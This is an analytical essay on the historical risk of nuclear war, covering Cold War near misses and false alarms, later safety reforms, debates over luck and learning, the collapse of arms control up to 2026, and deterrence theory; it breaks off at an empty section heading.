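When people's errors are correlated, the total risk is lower if any one of them can act alone, but higher if two must agree. If two officers each have a 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to fire, and their decisions are independent, the chance that both will do so is 1 in 10,000. If whatever misleads one usually misleads the other, the chance is closer to 1 in 100. The officers on B-59 had been through the same heat, exhaustion and explosions, so requiring several of them to agree was a weaker safeguard than their number suggests. If Orlov's account is right, the safeguard worked because Arkhipov and the political officer did not react as their captain did.

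## What crises and false alarms show about the risk

The confrontation aboard B-59 is one of dozens of incidents since 1945 that someone has called a near miss. Chatham House (2022), a policy institute in London, notes "a great deal of debate" about what counts as one. The incidents can be compared by what set each one off, which checks stood between it and the use of a weapon, and which check stopped it. An alarm that officers dismiss at the first of five checks is much less worrying than one that gets past four.

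### The Cuban missile crisis

In mid-October 1962 Kennedy learned from aerial photographs that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Most of his advisers first recommended bombing the sites. George Ball, one of the advisers, wrote that when they met again many years later, they agreed that a decision in the first 48 hours would almost certainly have been wrong and would have forced the Soviets to respond. Hellman cites this to support Kennedy's estimate that the odds of war were between one in three and even.

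In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, time was the safeguard that worked. Soviet leaders did not know that the Americans had found the missiles, so Kennedy could deliberate in secret for nearly a week before choosing a naval blockade. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

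It is unclear what Kennedy's odds referred to. Hellman presents them as the chance of nuclear war, but Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, presents them as the chance of war with the Soviet Union, which might have stayed conventional. Kennedy also didn't know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had smaller nuclear warheads, which made it less likely that a war would stay limited. Stigler finds it sobering that a president would start a confrontation at such odds, even if he had overestimated them. Bundy's estimate of one in a hundred is easier to reconcile with what Kennedy did later in the crisis, when he prepared a further concession in case the secret offer failed. Although Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, thinks many writers exaggerate nuclear dangers, he treats the crisis as a real threat of thermonuclear war, and arguably the last one.

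While the leaders bargained, their forces were on alert, which created dangers that neither leader had chosen. In Britain, crews kept 59 of 60 Thor missiles ready to fire within 15 minutes, according to Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016). *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes several false alarms. On 25 October an intruder at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, which turned out to be a bear, set off an alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong klaxon sounded, and nuclear-armed aircraft headed for the runway before the base discovered the mistake.

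Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile would hit Florida shortly after nine in the morning. A satellite had appeared on their radar while a test tape simulating an attack was running. The centre that should have told them about the satellite was busy with other work, and the other radars that could have revealed the mistake were not operating. The alarm ended when no explosion occurred. Several checks had failed together, which supports the more alarming interpretation. But as far as is known, neither incident brought anyone with the authority to order a launch close to ordering one.

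### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, had a more serious alarm on 9 November 1979. A technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape into a working computer, so screens showed a major Soviet attack. Missile crews went on high alert and bomber crews prepared to take off. Officers compared the computer display with data from the early warning radars and satellites, which showed no attack, and ended their conference after six minutes.

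In June 1980 a faulty computer chip repeatedly caused false warnings. As before, bomber crews prepared for takeoff, and officers ended the alerts because other warning systems showed no attack.

The sceptical reading is strong here because the check that worked both times was one the designers had intended, and nobody had to disobey an order or act on a hunch. The alarming reading concerns how long the check took. Hellman points out that some submarine missiles reach their targets in under ten minutes, so six minutes is a large part of their flight time. In a memo after the 1979 alarm, a State Department official wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about handling them disturbed him.

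*Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a fact sheet from NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, gives a more dramatic account of the 1980 alarm. It says that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told in an early morning call that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. Seconds later the number rose to 2,200. He was about to recommend a retaliatory strike when new data showed that the alarm was false. If this account is accurate, the error was caught very late, but other writers say the call came during the 1979 alarm.

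### Petrov's alarm in September 1983

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the control centre, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Chatham House's account of what he did relies mainly on his later interviews. He checked the other satellites, and their readings matched the warning. The computer rated the warning at its highest level of reliability, which made him suspicious because he did not think the system could be so certain in those conditions. Bad weather prevented a visual check, and he had no confirmation from radar. He also reasoned that a first strike would involve far more than five missiles and come from more than one base. He put the odds at 50/50 and reported a false alarm, which was correct, because the satellite's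 sensors had misread sunlight as missile launches.

Petrov was on duty only because a colleague was sick. He had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, and a different officer might have trusted it more. The alarm also came at a bad time, because on 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. Soviet ground controllers had taken it for an American spy plane.

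But Petrov could not launch anything. If he had reported an attack, his message would have gone to the warning system's headquarters, then the General Staff, and then the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Chatham House believes that Soviet policy at the time was to launch only under attack, not on a warning alone. The General Staff also had reason to doubt the satellites, since twelve had already failed. It may have received the alarm automatically, in which case Petrov was not the only one who held back.

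In this account, Petrov had several technical reasons to call the alarm false, whereas Lundgren assumed that Petrov had none. The account therefore supports Lundgren's lower estimate of the risk of accidental war, 15 per cent, over his main estimate of 35 per cent.

### Able Archer 83

Six weeks later, from 7 to 11 November, NATO staff practised the release of nuclear weapons in an annual exercise, Able Archer 83. This time the exercise followed a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe, and aircraft left their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Soviet planners knew that an exercise could hide preparations for an attack, because they had used one that way before invading Czechoslovakia in 1968. They put some nuclear forces on alert and reportedly moved 75 mobile missiles into the field. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, wrongly told its stations abroad that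 American forces had gone on alert.

Two things could have reassured Soviet commanders if they feared an attack. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy, later said he had looked for signs of an attack and told his handlers there were none. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, decided not to raise his own forces' alert level in response to the Soviet alert. The Conversation, an online magazine, suggests that he may have prevented an accidental nuclear war. In 1990 the American president's intelligence advisory board concluded that the Soviets had been "genuinely worried".

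Sceptics reply that the exercise does not appear in the available records of the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, and that several senior officials later denied knowing of any preparations to strike first. Some records remain secret, and Andropov was in hospital, so his colleagues may have talked at his bedside without taking notes. American intelligence files released in 2021 indicate that a Soviet air commander in Eastern Europe ordered his units to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. There is little evidence that Moscow was about to attack. The more likely danger was an accident or misjudgement among forces already on alert, and Perroots's decision reduced it.

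### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar detected a rocket off northern Norway. Its flight resembled that of a submarine-launched missile meant to explode high over Russia and blind the radars before a larger attack. It was a research rocket, and Norway had announced the launch, but nobody had passed the notice to the radar operators. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the briefcase from which a Russian president can authorise a nuclear launch. Russian satellites detected no further launches, and the alarm ended.

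In NTI's version, advisers told Yeltsin "We're under attack", and he learned that the rocket was harmless two minutes before his deadline to decide. Sceptics suspect that Yeltsin, who faced heavy criticism over the war in Chechnya, exaggerated a routine alert. Russia and the United States were on good terms, so a surprise attack was implausible. That helps explain why the alarm ended quietly, but it also means the incident shows little about what a leader would do with the same radar data during a crisis.

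### Luck or safeguards

The political scientist Scott Sagan brought several of these incidents to light in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He argues that complicated safeguards interact in unforeseen ways, so a backup can create a new way to fail. Two incidents listed by Baum and colleagues illustrate this. In November 1961 Strategic Air Command lost contact with both NORAD and the early warning radar at Thule in Greenland, which suggested an attack. A single switch in Colorado had failed, and this cut both links because the telephone company had not built the separate circuits it was supposed to provide. Bomber crews prepared for takeoff until an American bomber on patrol over Greenland made contact with the radar station. In January 1968 a bomber on the same kind of patrol crashed near the station with nuclear weapons aboard. If the station's alarm had also malfunctioned, it could have reported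 a nuclear explosion, and the patrol would have contributed to a false alarm.

The journalist Eric Schlosser, who wrote a history of American nuclear accidents, also doubts that safeguards are reliable. Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist, argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that confidence in people's ability to control nuclear crises is itself a danger. He also co-wrote Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), which concludes that the world "has, indeed, been lucky" and that individuals prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying instructions.

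Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, does not think luck explains why there has been no nuclear war. In *"On the brink"—really?* (2017), he examined 37 episodes, 12 of them technical incidents, and rated them from "not-so-close" to "very distant". In his view, the people in charge of nuclear weapons have been careful, with rare exceptions.

The two sides agree on many of the facts but disagree about whether an officer's good judgement counts as luck. Tertrais treats a careful officer as part of the system, while Pelopidas and his co-authors call a good outcome luck if it depended on who was on duty. Which view fits a case better depends on how many other officers would have done the same. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 most would have, since they only had to check the computer's warning against the radar data. It is uncertain whether most would have done what Petrov did, although others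 could still have stopped a launch after him. The case for luck is strongest in October 1962, when exhausted men on the submarine B-59 had a nuclear torpedo and no contact with Moscow.

### Why so many near misses are hard to believe

In December 2021 Julia Galef, host of the podcast *Rationally Speaking*, told Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival, that she would have given many of the near misses, taken one at a time, about a 25 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war. But the chance of surviving ten independent incidents at that level of risk is 0.75^10, or 5.6 per cent. She concluded that her estimates might be wrong. Ord agreed that such a result suggests a mistake, and said that very little has been written about how to assign probabilities to events whose outcome is already known.

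The estimates may be right, and the world may have been very lucky. They imply a 5.6 per cent chance of surviving all ten incidents, or about one in eighteen, which is far from impossible. But if the true risk was 2 per cent per incident, that chance was 82 per cent, which makes the record about fifteen times more likely. Someone who initially gave the higher risk estimate a probability of 80 per cent and the lower one 20 per cent should now give the higher one only about 22 per cent. Observation selection effects do little to weaken this evidence against the higher estimate, because most of these wars would have left many survivors.

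The incidents may also not have been independent. Suppose the outcomes of all ten depended on a shared factor, such as how careful officers are. If officers are careless, each incident has a 45 per cent chance of causing a war, and if they are careful, the chance is 5 per cent. If the two cases are equally likely, the average risk is still 25 per cent per incident, but the chance of surviving all ten rises from 5.6 to 30 per cent. After ten incidents had ended safely, it would be almost certain that officers were careful, and the estimated risk of the next incident causing a war would be about 5 per cent.

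So dependence between incidents makes survival less surprising, but it also gives a reason to lower estimates of the risk. Dependence doesn't help someone who still thinks, after nine safe outcomes, that the tenth incident had a 25 per cent chance of ending in war. Chances that already take earlier escapes into account can be multiplied together, just like yearly hazards.

The most likely explanation is that 25 per cent is too high for most incidents. People who judge a false alarm by how frightening it sounds can easily forget the checks that remained. If an alarm had to pass three more checks, each with a one-in-five chance of failing, the risk was 0.8 per cent if the checks were independent and higher if they tended to fail together. The average risk can be low even if one or two incidents were very dangerous. If the missile crisis carried a one-in-three risk and the other nine incidents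 1 per cent each, the chance of surviving all ten was 61 per cent.

### A list of sixty incidents

Baum and colleagues compiled 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, including the Second World War, which did. They sorted the incidents into 14 scenarios, which fall into four broad groups.

| How a nuclear war could start | Incidents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A government deliberately escalates a war or crisis | 29 | Cuban missile crisis, Kargil |
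| A war or crisis escalates against the leaders' wishes | 5 | B-59, the bear at Duluth |
| An accident, theft or terrorist bomb looks like an attack | 11 | Goldsboro, Thule |
| A false alarm looks like an attack | 15 | NORAD in 1979, Petrov, Able Archer |

Their model has two branches. In one, a government knows that nobody has attacked it with nuclear weapons but strikes first because of some other threat. In the other, it wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has begun and strikes in what it takes for retaliation. The yearly rate of nuclear war is

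λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂

where λ₁ is how often serious threats arise in a year and p₁ is the chance that such a threat leads to a first strike. For false beliefs of attack, λ₂ and p₂ are the corresponding figures. A crisis can raise all four numbers at once, because it creates more threats and false alarms and makes leaders readier to act on them.

The list provides some evidence about λ₁ and λ₂ but much less about p₁ and p₂. Baum and colleagues therefore give no probability of war, and say that experts disagree about how close the incidents came to it. The entries also vary greatly in seriousness. They include the Islamic State's attempt to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist, and a 1990 study of nuclear options against Iraq that Dick Cheney, then US defence secretary, said he had ordered out of curiosity.

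### What secrecy hides and retelling adds

Ten of the 15 false alarms on the list happened on the American side, four on the Soviet or Russian side and one in France. None comes from China, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, though these countries' warning systems and crews have probably made at least one serious mistake. Baum and colleagues think they found a relatively large share of American incidents because the United States is more open and researchers have studied it more.

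The public learned of Petrov's alarm only in the 1990s, from a retired Soviet general's memoirs. The political scientist Andrew Bennett expects the real number of close calls to be higher than public sources show, even after researchers improve the existing lists. The American government officially recognises 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons, but *Near-misses, close calls, and early warnings* (Drollette, 2023) reports Schlosser's view that the real number is probably in the hundreds. When Schlosser requested records of American nuclear accidents, he received a 245-page document that covered only ten years.

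Retelling tends to make the known incidents more dramatic. The Conversation credits Petrov with keeping the alarm from his superiors, and Baum and colleagues also write that he declined to report it. In Chatham House's fuller account, he reported it as a false alarm, so his superiors knew and did not act either. Accounts of the Goldsboro crash also differ. Perkins writes that two of three safety mechanisms failed, Baum and colleagues write that five of six failed, and NTI writes that all but one failed. All three agree that a single mechanism held, but the outcome sounds much luckier if five others failed than if two did.

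Some stories depend on one witness. John Bordne, who served in an American missile crew on Okinawa, said that crews there were ordered to launch 32 nuclear missiles on 28 October 1962. By his account, they hesitated because the order had not come with the highest alert level, and their superiors withdrew it when they questioned this. Others dispute his account, and the order may never have been given. Archives can also be misleading. In 1989 East German intelligence officers shredded many files but kept those that made their agents look competent or cast them as peacemakers.

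Secrecy mostly makes the number of incidents look too small, while exaggeration makes the known ones look too dangerous, so the two errors do not cancel out. Correcting both would produce a longer list of incidents, most of them less alarming.

### How often the checks are tested

Baum and colleagues count the Second World War as the only nuclear war in 72 years, which gives a yearly rate of one in 72, and they treat near misses as a reason to put the rate higher. This follows only if the near misses carried a substantial risk, which Tertrais disputes. Counting near misses does not show how dangerous they were, just as counting the people able to launch a weapon did not change the total risk. If the 59 incidents since 1945 were equally dangerous, the upper bound on the risk of each is about 5 per cent. That is equivalent to 4 per cent a year, the same upper bound that 72 years without nuclear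 use gives. A newly declassified false alarm should therefore raise the estimate of how often alarms occur and lower the estimate of how dangerous each one is, unless the files also show how many checks had failed.

False alarms have often tested the first checks in the American warning system. Hellman cites 3,703 low-level false alerts in 1979 and the first half of 1980. In the data used by Barrett and colleagues, no more than two alarms a year went beyond a first conference of officers. An essay from CRASSH, a research centre in Cambridge, says it is somewhat reassuring that one stage seldom leads to the next, but warns that even a small chance of escalation is too much with so many incidents.

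Later checks have had far fewer tests. If a check has held in all 300 tests, the 95 per cent upper bound on its chance of failing is about 1 per cent. After ten tests without a failure the bound is 26 per cent, and after one it is 95 per cent. The last check is a national leader's own decision. Only one false alarm is known to have tested it, the Norwegian rocket, which came in a calm year. There is no well-documented case of a leader having to judge a false warning of attack during a crisis.

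## Reforms after crises and false alarms

After many Cold War crises and accidents, governments changed how they exchanged messages, flew bombers or handled warnings, though not every reform followed a particular scare. If those changes worked and lasted, the yearly risk of nuclear use has fallen since 1962, and a forecast based on the Cold War rate is too high.

| Reform | What came before it | Failure it should block |
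|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Cuban missile crisis | Leaders' messages arrive too late |
| End of airborne alert, 1968 | Bomber crashes at Palomares and Thule | A crash scatters plutonium, sets off a bomb or looks like an attack |
| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Collisions and mock attacks between the two navies | Ships start a fight that neither government ordered |
| Changes to American warning computers, from 1979 | False alarms of 1979 and 1980 | Test data or a faulty part imitates an attack |
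| Risk reduction centres and launch notification, 1987–88 | The tension of 1983, but no single incident | Officers mistake a missile test for an attack |
| Detargeting, 1994 | The end of the Cold War | A missile launched by accident hits a city |

### What the reforms changed

During the missile crisis, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. He eventually broadcast his replies on Moscow radio to save time. The hotline, a direct teleprinter link between the two capitals, solved that problem. In the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about twenty messages on it. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Johnson used the line to explain why American carrier aircraft were flying towards the fighting. This removed one possible cause of misunderstanding,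 though nobody knows whether such a misunderstanding would have led to war. The hotline is much less useful in a false alarm that leaves a leader only minutes to decide.

Ending airborne alert had the clearest measurable effect. In the 1960s the United States constantly kept up to a dozen armed bombers in the air, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. It cut the number after the Palomares crash of 1966 and stopped the flights almost at once after the crash near Thule in January 1968. The American government's list of 32 serious nuclear weapon accidents covers 1950 to 1980, and only two happened after Thule, the 1968 sinking of a submarine with nuclear torpedoes aboard and the 1980 explosion of a missile in its silo in Arkansas. The United States gave up little by ending the flights, because by 1968 it had about a thousand land-based missiles as well as its missile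 submarines and no longer depended on bombers in the air.

Incidents between ships were more frequent. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. The 1972 agreement required captains to keep clear of each other and not to aim their guns at the other side's ships in mock attacks, and the two navies met every year to review complaints. American naval officials reported that dangerous encounters became much rarer. But the agreement could not stop deliberate collisions, such as when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988. It also did little to prevent collisions between submerged submarines, which continued into the 1990s.

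After a training tape caused a false alarm in 1979, NORAD built a separate test centre so that nobody would run simulated attacks on the working computers. After a faulty chip caused more false alarms in 1980, it added error checks to its messages. The public record contains no later American false alarm of the same kind, but it is incomplete.

The risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow opened in 1988 and exchange notices around the clock. Under an agreement of the same year, each side tells the other at least a day ahead when and where it will test a long-range missile. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, American officials also used the centres on 11 September 2001 to reassure the Kremlin that their defensive measures were not aimed at Russia. The centres were still working in November 2024, after the war in Ukraine had ended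 most other contact. Russia used them that month to warn the United States about half an hour before it fired a new intermediate-range missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

But the 1988 agreement covered only American and Soviet missiles, so it did not apply to the Norwegian research rocket of 1995. That alarm helped prompt a plan for a joint centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would share warning data. The two presidents signed an agreement to create the centre in 2000, but it never opened.

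Detargeting was mostly symbolic. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin pledged to aim their missiles away from each other's countries, so that one launched by accident would land in the ocean. J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy scholar who worked on the Senate's approval of an arms treaty in 2010, points out that crews can retarget the missiles in seconds. The pledge also doesn't prevent a leader from ordering a launch because of a false alarm, and Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase in response to one eight months after the pledge took effect. Scoblic thinks a less famous US policy from 2010 mattered more. It limited each American land-based missile to one warhead, a change Russia did not make. With one warhead each, the missiles are less attractive targets, and a president is under less pressure to use them before losing them.

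These effects are all on the number of accidents, collisions and misunderstandings. Nobody has measured an effect on the chance of war, and Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors, warns that experts often do not know which measures would work best and have no way to find out. In terms of Baum and colleagues' model, the reforms probably reduced how often false alarms and threats arise, but there is much less evidence that they changed how a leader would respond to one.

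### The case that accidental war has become less likely

The forecaster Peter Wildeford thinks the danger has fallen. In *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* (2022), he counts ten accidental incidents that had a real chance of leading to a nuclear exchange. They were most frequent in the 1960s, and the last was in 1995. He puts the chance of another between 2022 and 2032 at 28 per cent, and the chance that any one incident leads to a nuclear exchange at 5 per cent. Together these give a risk of about 2 per cent for the decade, or 0.2 per cent a year.

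If the public has heard of every incident, the drop in known incidents since 1995 is unlikely to be chance. Ten are known from the fifty years to 1995, or one every five years, and at that rate the chance of none in the next 27 years would be about 0.5 per cent. If half of all incidents since 1995 are still secret, the chance of hearing of none rises to 7 per cent, and if nine in ten are secret, it is 58 per cent. One commenter on Wildeford's post thinks many are still secret, and cites Sagan, who wrote that the cases he had found were probably "just the tip of the iceberg" because the archive work was so hard.

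At least one later event arguably belongs on the list. In March 2022, two months before Wildeford's post, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to admit it publicly. The two countries' agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile tests did not cover cruise missile tests. Pakistan did not retaliate.

Even if incidents have become rarer, that may not be because institutions learned from them. Of the causes Wildeford gives, only better warning technology is clearly a lesson from past errors. The others are the fall in the world's arsenals from over 63,000 weapons to under 14,000 and the calmer politics after the Cold War, though he thought that calm might already be ending. Another commenter expects the risk to rise by at least half if China prepares to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, partly because a new system will have early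 faults.

Wildeford also argues that each year without an incident should lower the estimate of future risk, and that the risk was therefore higher in the past than it will be in the future. The first claim is right, but the second does not follow. If the yearly risk has been constant but unknown, a safe year lowers the estimate for 1965 as well as for 2035. The Latecomer's *Decreasing the Risk of Nuclear War Is Hard, but Possible* may make a similar mistake when it cautions against compounding yearly risks because nuclear war may become less likely the longer people avoid it. Avoiding war reduces the actual risk only if it changes what governments do, in addition to lowering forecasters' estimates.

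Scoblic's critique of a forecasting group called Samotsvety shows that the evidence leaves room for opposite conclusions. In March 2022 the group appeared to start from Rodriguez's estimate of a 0.38 per cent annual chance of a US–Russian nuclear war and lower it, because governments had learned from close calls and had new ways to calm a crisis. Its example of a new method was the hotline, which had existed since 1963. Scoblic raised the same estimate to 0.65 per cent because most of the arms treaties between the two countries had collapsed. He added that the American and Russian presidents, and not only historians, have to know the lessons of a close call, and important documents on Able Archer had become public only in 2021.

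### Sagan's case against learning

Sagan gives reasons to expect organisations to learn badly even from the errors they know about. He built on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that serious accidents are normal in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and react to one another too fast for anyone to step in. He used the nuclear record to test the opposite view, that an organisation can run such a system safely for a very long time if its leaders put safety first, build in backups and learn by trial and error.

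Learning by trial and error requires people to report the errors. An officer who reports one may damage his own career and his unit's reputation, and secrecy prevents outsiders from checking. Commanders often find it easier to blame the person at the controls than to admit a bad design. A 2014 scandal fits this account. The US Air Force found that dozens of missile officers in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating, and investigators partly blamed commanders who expected perfect scores.

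In the United States, test tapes caused false reports of an attack in October 1962 and again in 1979. The second incident led NORAD to build its separate test centre. In August 2007, nearly forty years after armed bombers stopped flying patrols, an air force crew in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear cruise missiles onto a bomber. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and it took about 36 hours for anyone to notice what they were.

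The false alarms of 1980 illustrate Sagan's argument that a safeguard can create a new way to fail. As a safeguard, NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts so that the posts would notice at once if a line went dead. The messages had the same form as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would be. A faulty chip began to replace zeros with twos, and the displays showed hundreds and then thousands of missiles, an alarm the chip could not have produced without the test messages.

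Backups can also make people careless, because each person assumes that somebody else will catch a mistake. But Sagan's argument does not show that a repair leaves the danger as high as before. That would require the new ways to fail to be about as likely and as serious as the old ones, and the record of bomber accidents after 1968 is evidence against this. A repaired system can still surprise its operators, but less often. His evidence is stronger against the idea that the danger keeps falling towards zero, because it will probably level off above zero if an organisation forgets old lessons and adds new faults.

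### What a falling hazard does to the argument

Suppose that the hazard was 3 per cent a year in 1945 and has halved every 15 years since. If it falls smoothly and never stops, the yearly hazards over all time add up to

0.03 × 15 / ln 2 ≈ 0.65

where ln 2, about 0.69, is the natural logarithm of 2. The chance that the catastrophe ever happens is then 1 − e^(−0.65), or about 48 per cent. If the hazard stayed at 3 per cent, the chance would tend to certainty.

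Almost all of the 48 per cent falls in the first decades. By 2026 the hazard would be down to 0.07 per cent a year, and the total risk for all future years would be about 1.5 per cent. Someone who believed in this rate of learning could accept that the Cold War was very dangerous and still expect nuclear war never to happen.

The years without use cannot show whether that belief is right. If the hazard started at 3 per cent a year and halved every 15 years, the chance of 81 safe years was 53 per cent, against 8 per cent at a constant 3 per cent and 44 per cent at a constant 1 per cent. The record therefore fits learning much better than a constant high hazard, but a constant 1 per cent explains it nearly as well. If the hazard has been halving, the danger is almost over, but a constant 1 per cent would make nuclear use nearly certain within a few centuries.

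The annual hazard also has to keep falling for catastrophe to remain unlikely. If it stayed at its 2026 level, the chance of catastrophe would pass 50 per cent after about a thousand years. If it rose to 1 per cent, ten years at that level would add a risk of nearly 10 per cent, more than six times the total risk from all future centuries under a continued decline.

### The lapse of arms control

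Several agreements that had made the Cold War rivals more predictable to each other have ended since 2002. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences that year. The ban on intermediate-range missiles, which had removed the Pershing II from Europe, ended in 2019, and the United States and Russia then both left the treaty that let them photograph each other's territory from the air.

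The last one, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers until it expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial critical of all three of the largest nuclear powers, President Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for a time, but President Trump turned this down. The American government wants any new treaty to include China. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), so China has little reason to accept limits.

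Just after New START expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months. By October, that deal also seems to have ended. In *Садитесь, тройка!*, the Russian newspaper Kommersant described the two countries as having, for the first time since the 1970s, no arms control treaties, tacit understandings or negotiations.

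The part of the Cold War system most directly aimed at accidents, including the reforms that followed the false alarms, has survived the end of New START. Kommersant notes that a September 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on reducing the risk of nuclear war is still in force. It requires each side to tell the other at once about an unexplained nuclear incident or a suspicious object on its warning screens. The European Council on Foreign Relations reports that the United States and Russia still carry out a range of such measures. The end of New START removes the cap on arsenals and the right to inspect them, although inspections had already stopped in 2020. Each side now has to guess more about the other's forces.

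Nuclear testing is in dispute as well. Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 2023. Late in 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume tests, and Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which both deny. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports a UN warning that one new test could set off others. According to Kommersant's *WSJ*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, American officials have quietly pressed China about suspected small tests at its Lop Nur site and proposed placing sensors there. The international monitoring network can detect explosions down to about 500 tonnes of TNT, so it may not be able to confirm or rule out smaller ones. The treaty's on-site inspections could help, but they cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, and nine of the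 44 countries that must ratify it first have not done so.

Governments have also broken off talks. The United States ended its dialogue with Russia on strategic stability after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. China and the United States met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, adds that the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. It also expresses doubt that treaties like those of the superpower era can work among three large nuclear powers.

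On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan and Gorbachev had first endorsed that formula in 1985, and five nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the 2026 statement sets out no steps for limiting arsenals or managing the risks.

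The largest gap is between the United States and China, which have barely any of the agreements that Washington and Moscow built up after their own scares. China gave notice of its submarine missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, but did so voluntarily. A week before Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI-Led Delegation Advances U.S.-China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue in Beijing* reported a meeting on accidental and unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, at which former officials represented the American side. At the summit, Xi called for the three countries to "establish crisis communication and prevention mechanisms" (DeCamp, 2026, *Trump, Putin, and Xi Hold Historic Trilateral Summit on APEC Sidelines*). The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first such mechanism eight months after the Cuban missile crisis made the need for one clear.

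## How deterrence restrains use and what it leaves unexplained

Hotlines and launch notices can clear up a misunderstanding, but they give no reason for restraint to a leader who wants to attack. Deterrence is the usual explanation for why no such leader has used nuclear weapons since 1945.

### Why striking first does not pay

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz distinguishes deterrence from defence. A defender tries to make an attack fail. A state that relies on deterrence may be unable to stop the attack, but it can do so much damage in return that attacking isn't worthwhile.

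Deterrence requires a second-strike capability, meaning that enough weapons survive an attack for the country to retaliate. Missile submarines are the best example, because an attacker cannot find and sink them all at once. Waltz cites an estimate that even the best-timed Soviet attack of the mid-1980s would leave the United States with about 6,400 warheads. About 1,000 warheads, which some six submarines could carry, could destroy three quarters of Soviet industrial targets.

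The table shows invented costs for two hostile states, A and B, on a scale where 100 is complete destruction.

| What happens | Cost to A and B if both forces can survive an attack | Cost to A and B if neither force can |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| A strikes first | 100 and 100 | 20 and 100 |
| B strikes first | 100 and 100 | 100 and 20 |
| Both strike at once | 100 and 100 | 60 and 60 |

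If both forces can survive a first strike, a state that strikes first brings about its own destruction, so it should wait unless it is certain that the other side will strike. If neither force can survive, striking first prevents most of the damage. Suppose state A loses 100 if it waits and B strikes, 60 if it strikes when B was about to, and 20 if it strikes when B was not. Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B is about to strike. A's expected loss is 100q if it waits and 20(1 − q) + 60q, or 20 + 40q, if it strikes. When q is above one third, striking is the better choice for A, even though both states would be best off if neither struck.

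B can make the same calculation, and each side knows that the other can. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1958) examined whether each side's fear of the other's fear could multiply a small initial chance of attack until two rational players went to war. Second-strike forces reduce this danger because they remove most of the advantage of striking first.

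The threat to retaliate must also be credible. Destroying the attacker's cities won't restore a country that lies in ruins, so a calculating leader might decide not to retaliate. But the attacker need not be sure of retaliation to be deterred. If an attack would gain it the equivalent of 5 on the table's scale, a chance of retaliation above 5 per cent makes the expected loss greater than the gain. Threats made on behalf of allies are harder to believe. Waltz recounts that Britain and France wanted their own weapons partly because they doubted that the United States would risk its cities for theirs.

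### More armed states and the total risk

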